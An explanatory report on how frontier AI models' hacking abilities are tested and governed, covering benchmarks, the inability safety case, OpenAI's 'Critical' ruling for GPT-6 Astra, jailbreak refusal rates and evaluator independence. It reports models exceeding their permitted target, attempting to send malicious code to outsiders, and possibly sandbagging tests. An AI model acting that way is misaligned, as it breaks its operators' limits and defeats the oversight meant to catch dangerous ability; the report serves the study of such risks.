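If an attack had 20 equally hard steps and allowed one try at each, a model that completed 10% of its attacks would have to succeed at each step about 89% of the time, because 0.89^20 ≈ 0.1. Raising the odds at every step by a factor of 1.7 would bring the success rate per step to about 93% and the share of completed attacks to about 25%. That is a large gain from a modest improvement, but well short of 11 successes out of 11. To complete 90% of attacks, the model would need to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time.

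The calculation is only an illustration, because real attacks have steps of unequal difficulty and agents can retry after a failure. A more likely explanation is that Astra is much better at one or two steps that blocked Sol. This fits AISI's observation that the Astra models got in by doing original security research, as well as the uneven results on other hacking tests. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%.

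The general index can hide such an improvement because it averages over skills. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Hacking skill affects the general index even less, because Epoch AI excludes many of its Cyber-ECI benchmarks from it. A specialised index partly solves this problem, but somebody has to build and run the hacking tests first.

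Dedicated tests can also hide differences between models. Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but the gap became clear only with newer, harder tests. Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had argued that it was no better. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

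The comparison between Astra and Sol shows that, of two models with similar general scores, one can reach a level of ability that matters to an attacker while the other does not. But it covers only one pair of models and one network, and AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded under other conditions, so it does not show that general scores usually miss such differences.

### High scores and real work

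A general score can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. In a November follow-up, Hong found that even the two newer models at the top of the ECI did not meet the standard for an employee.

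The October report gives several reasons for the gap. People often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones instead of with human workers, and they prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train models for the test. Real work also requires a model to find out what the job involves and deal with complications.

An attacker would face similar complications, so a high index score is weak evidence that a model could carry out an entire real attack. Dedicated tests share some of these weaknesses, since a cyber range also gives the agent a clear goal and an automatic check for success.

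General scores are even less useful for predicting propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model will go beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in public, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, however, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders much more often than Sol. The two tests ranked the models in opposite orders, so no single measure of general ability could have predicted both results.

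### When is a general score enough?

A general score is most useful for deciding which models to test first. Zero Energy has made the index more useful for this, because testers now know that one model at about 162 points failed on the range and another at 166 succeeded. A new model near or above those scores should get a full test as soon as possible. GLM-5.2, at 152, is about 10 points below Sol, a gap of more than eight months of progress. It would be surprising if it succeeded, so testers with limited time could reasonably leave it until later.

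An unexpected rise in the general score is also a good reason to run dedicated tests earlier, before anyone knows which abilities have improved. A score in line with expectations offers limited reassurance, because one dangerous skill can improve sharply while the average follows its usual trend.

Specialised models need their own tests, whatever their general score. Epoch AI warns that they can score low on the index while being very capable in their own field. The small models trained for AISI's persuasion experiments are an example.

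Dedicated tests are also needed when the danger depends on something besides the model's ability. A general score does not measure how well a filter blocks requests for help with a weapon, or whether a novice can follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

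## What is decided on the strength of the results?

After testing a new model, a company has to decide whether to release it, who may use it and what protection it needs. Several developers have published policies that tie these decisions to capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for cybersecurity and a more serious "Critical" threshold.

The case for release is simplest when a model is clearly below the threshold. The company can then argue that the model cannot do the harmful thing, so it would be safe in that respect even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument.

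### The inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument in full for cyberattacks. The paper, from AISI and the AI governance research centre GovAI, presents it as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. One branch covers someone with a technical background but little security knowledge who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testers set hacking tasks and estimate how people at different skill levels would do on them without AI. If the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, it doesn't provide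 the uplift the threat requires. Developers should test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The threat models cover every serious way the model could cause the harm.
2. The test tasks are no harder than the real harm, so a model that fails them would also fail at the harm.
3. The testers' elicitation was good enough.
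4. The ability will not grow to a dangerous level before the next test.

Goemans and colleagues examine the first three in detail and touch on the last. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart discuss all four and argue that developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions. Both worked at MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit.

### Objections to each premise

A developer can test only for threats that somebody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart say that to rule out misuse, testers must find every route to harm that attackers could find, which is hard if the attackers work for a well-resourced state. They think it is even harder to justify assuming that testers have found every route when an AI acts by itself, since it might notice routes that people would miss.

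Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can list attacks that don't exist yet. For those attacks, they rely on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They also say this might fail, because the harm could come faster than the response and a company has strong incentives to keep a model on sale. The plan is very weak for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall published weights.

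The second premise fails if there is an easier way to cause the harm than the one the testers chose. For example, AISI's self-replication tests included stealing a model's weights, but an agent that can run on a freely available model doesn't need to steal any. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify the premise for misuse if they understood the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for autonomous AI, which might use methods that no human would use and that don't require the tested skills.

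The template addresses this by checking the tasks against evidence about people. Experts can estimate how an attacker of a given skill would score, or researchers can measure it in an experiment with volunteers, who may be less determined than criminals. The template also recommends that outsiders check the choice of tasks, because a company in a hurry to release a model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies a similar standard to agent tests in general. It says that they give a rough signal, but treats weak evidence of validity as "a governance failure" when a deployment decision depends on the result.

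Testers can more easily defend their elicitation as adequate for misuse than for autonomy, because they can have better access to the model than attackers do. They can fine-tune a version without refusals, while customers get only monitored access to the ordinary one. Testers then need to get more out of the model than attackers could, but don't necessarily need to find its limit. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights. Goemans and colleagues warn that even with a closed model, a state might have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training examples than the testers have. They suggest setting thresholds low enough to allow for this.

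For autonomous AI, testers need to get close to the model's limit. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could show that they had, since the model might be sandbagging or there might be techniques the testers don't know about. Also, a model that fails a handful of times could still have a substantial success rate.

As for the fourth premise, a released model's weights stay the same, but people build better tools around it, and the developer is usually training a successor. Developers therefore look for precursor abilities, weaker skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the gap between the two is long enough to run a test in. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one. The same underlying improvement might produce both abilities at once.

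The usual reply is to test often and set the threshold well below the danger. A rough calculation shows how large the margin might have to be. Suppose the length of hacking tasks a model can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, and testers return every three months:

growth between tests = 2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.6

But Claude Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Adding a jump of that size gives:

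growth between tests = 2^(10/4.7) ≈ 4.4

A threshold set at half the dangerous level would be low enough in the first case and far too high in the second.

The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the premises were independent, the developer could be only about 66% sure that all four were true (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). To be 95% sure of all four, it would need to be almost 99% sure of each. The model might still be safe if a premise were false, but the inability argument would no longer show it.

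These objections weaken claims about autonomous AI much more than they weaken claims about misuse. For a closed model and an attacker with little skill, testers can gather reasonable evidence for every premise except the last, and they can partly address that one by testing again.

### OpenAI's "Critical" decision

The inability argument no longer works once a model passes the tests, or once testers can't tell whether it is past the threshold. OpenAI reached that point with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" ability in the model, based on early tests and expert assessments. The company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only "High".

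A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI changed how it handled Astra before establishing that the model met either one. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, and began monitoring its reasoning whenever it ran as an agent, including during training. METR's 2024 protocol also recommends caution when there is doubt.

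On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the public test of browser exploits, but the model's training data might have included the solutions, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

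Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability. The published examples show less clearly that the model met the exact wording of the first condition, which refers to "many" critical systems. Irregular found that Astra had not managed to attack fully hardened targets, but this need not contradict OpenAI, because a model can meet the first condition without completing whole attacks. A mistaken "Critical" label would do less harm than a mistaken "High" one.

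OpenAI released the model that month despite the label, arguing that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In its safety case, OpenAI now had to show that criminals could not access the ability and that the model would not use it without permission.

To guard against criminal use, OpenAI combined trained refusals with filters, monitoring across conversations and stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. To guard against unauthorised action by the model, it used alignment training and monitors that can stop a task. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve security, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. It expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

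Evidence about safeguards has its own weaknesses. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If an attacker tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). The filters and monitors should lower that figure, but OpenAI's refusal rate doesn't show by how much. These safeguards wouldn't help if someone stole the weights, so the case also depends on the company's security.

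A similar change is under way for AI research. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

### Who controls the evidence?

OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold, led the testing and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Outside testers can challenge such decisions, but they usually depend on the company for evidence about unreleased models.

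METR accepts secrecy as a condition of this access. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. AISI also uses codenames, one for each main company and another for each pre-release test.

The company's control over what METR publishes has varied widely. The most detailed terms are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

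| Work in 2026 | The company's control |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, September | METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text |
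| Assessment of Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether findings depended on it |

Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access for the November assessment than METR had expected, though the company could decline individual requests. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

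Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

That defence has some merit, because anyone worried about the pace of AI has a reason not to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much of it would have helped a competitor. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of what is missing.

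A company can also leave evidence out of its own report instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress.

Companies can use an outside assessment to support their own conclusions. In its release document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated that the findings of METR's external testing were consistent with the company's view that the models' effect on AI research was in line with existing trends. However, METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, ran only a few tests of its own, and based its assessment mainly on trends and on what Anthropic had told it. METR's agreement is therefore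 weaker confirmation than the term "external testing" suggests.

### Can an evaluator inside the company stay independent?

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and publish reasoned conclusions. It also wants them to be experts who own no shares in the company they assess. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

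Closer access should make it harder for a company to mislead an evaluator, but it also gives the evaluator more to lose if the relationship ends. METR did the Mythos 5.1 work under an unpaid agreement, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs companies to keep granting it access.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May 2026, it publicly concluded that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, and by August Anthropic was giving it more access than before. This shows that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access, but the example involves only one company, which has chosen to present itself as open to scrutiny.

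In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, as scientists do, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this would make it much harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She thinks it would also let competing companies learn from each other's safety work, which is legally and socially difficult to share in private. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

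The November assessment falls well short of this standard, but its disclosure rules at least prevented Anthropic from hiding that important evidence was missing.

### What can AISI and METR do with a result?

| | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Main audience | Government and the developer, with some results for the public | The public, with private reports for some companies |
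| What it holds back | Sensitive test methods, dangerous findings and commercial secrets | Companies' confidential information, unless they agree to its release |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

AISI can have an effect without publishing. It aims to report to a developer before release, while there is still time to fix a weak safeguard, and it can warn the parts of government that would respond to an attack. It can also use secret information about attackers that METR would never see. METR has more reason to publish because its stated purpose is to inform the public, but what it can reveal depends on the agreement it has made.

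The time a company allows also limits what AISI can find out. In its first year, the AI Security Institute planned tests in three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- A standard evaluation, with specially developed elicitation and some expert testing, takes one to two weeks.
- The most thorough evaluation, which can include trials with people, may take several weeks.

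Worrying results in one tier of testing are meant to trigger the next, so a company that allows only a few days for testing may get a result that AISI would regard as preliminary. To save time, AISI designs the tests, plans the analysis and drafts the report's structure before it receives the model. Doing this in advance also makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

AISI wrote in the same period that the science was too immature for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. METR likewise does not claim to audit companies. So if a company says that AISI or METR has tested its model, that does not mean the model passed an inspection.

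### Voluntary access or legal powers?

Ministers have so far kept AISI's access voluntary, although a committee of MPs has listed the lack of legal powers among the gaps in British regulation.

Evaluators get help and information through cooperation that would be hard to specify in a law. The AI Security Institute asks for regular discussions with the developer's staff, who know how to get good performance from the model. A company forced to take part could hand over the model and provide very little help. METR's work at Anthropic also drew on interviews and internal records that a legal right to test a finished model might not have covered. Ministers also say that a country regulating alone could lose access to foreign technology.

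The main weakness of voluntary access is that a developer with something to hide can refuse, allow too little time or choose a less demanding evaluator. Pledges may reduce this problem. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But a pledge to work with evaluators does not settle what they may see and publish.

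A government could keep the existing voluntary arrangements and use a legal right of access only when a company refused. That would address the most obvious gap in the voluntary system, although a developer might still withhold its product from Britain.

### What must developers test by law?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers, and Britain has no equivalent law. *Measurement Without Validity* cites the Act as requiring evidence of comprehensive risk assessment for general-purpose AI models. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.

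A duty to test does not guarantee useful tests. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A developer could therefore report many general benchmark scores without giving any direct evidence about loss of control.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. They think nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions about autonomous AI, so a strict version of this rule could halt work on the most advanced models even if the tests revealed no unacceptable danger.

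Cotra doubts that outsiders can verify much yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She would put more effort into producing evidence. Her doubts are a good objection to a law that relies on auditors to certify models as safe, but a much weaker one to a duty to disclose assumptions, since a company can say what its safety argument depends on before anyone knows how to test it.
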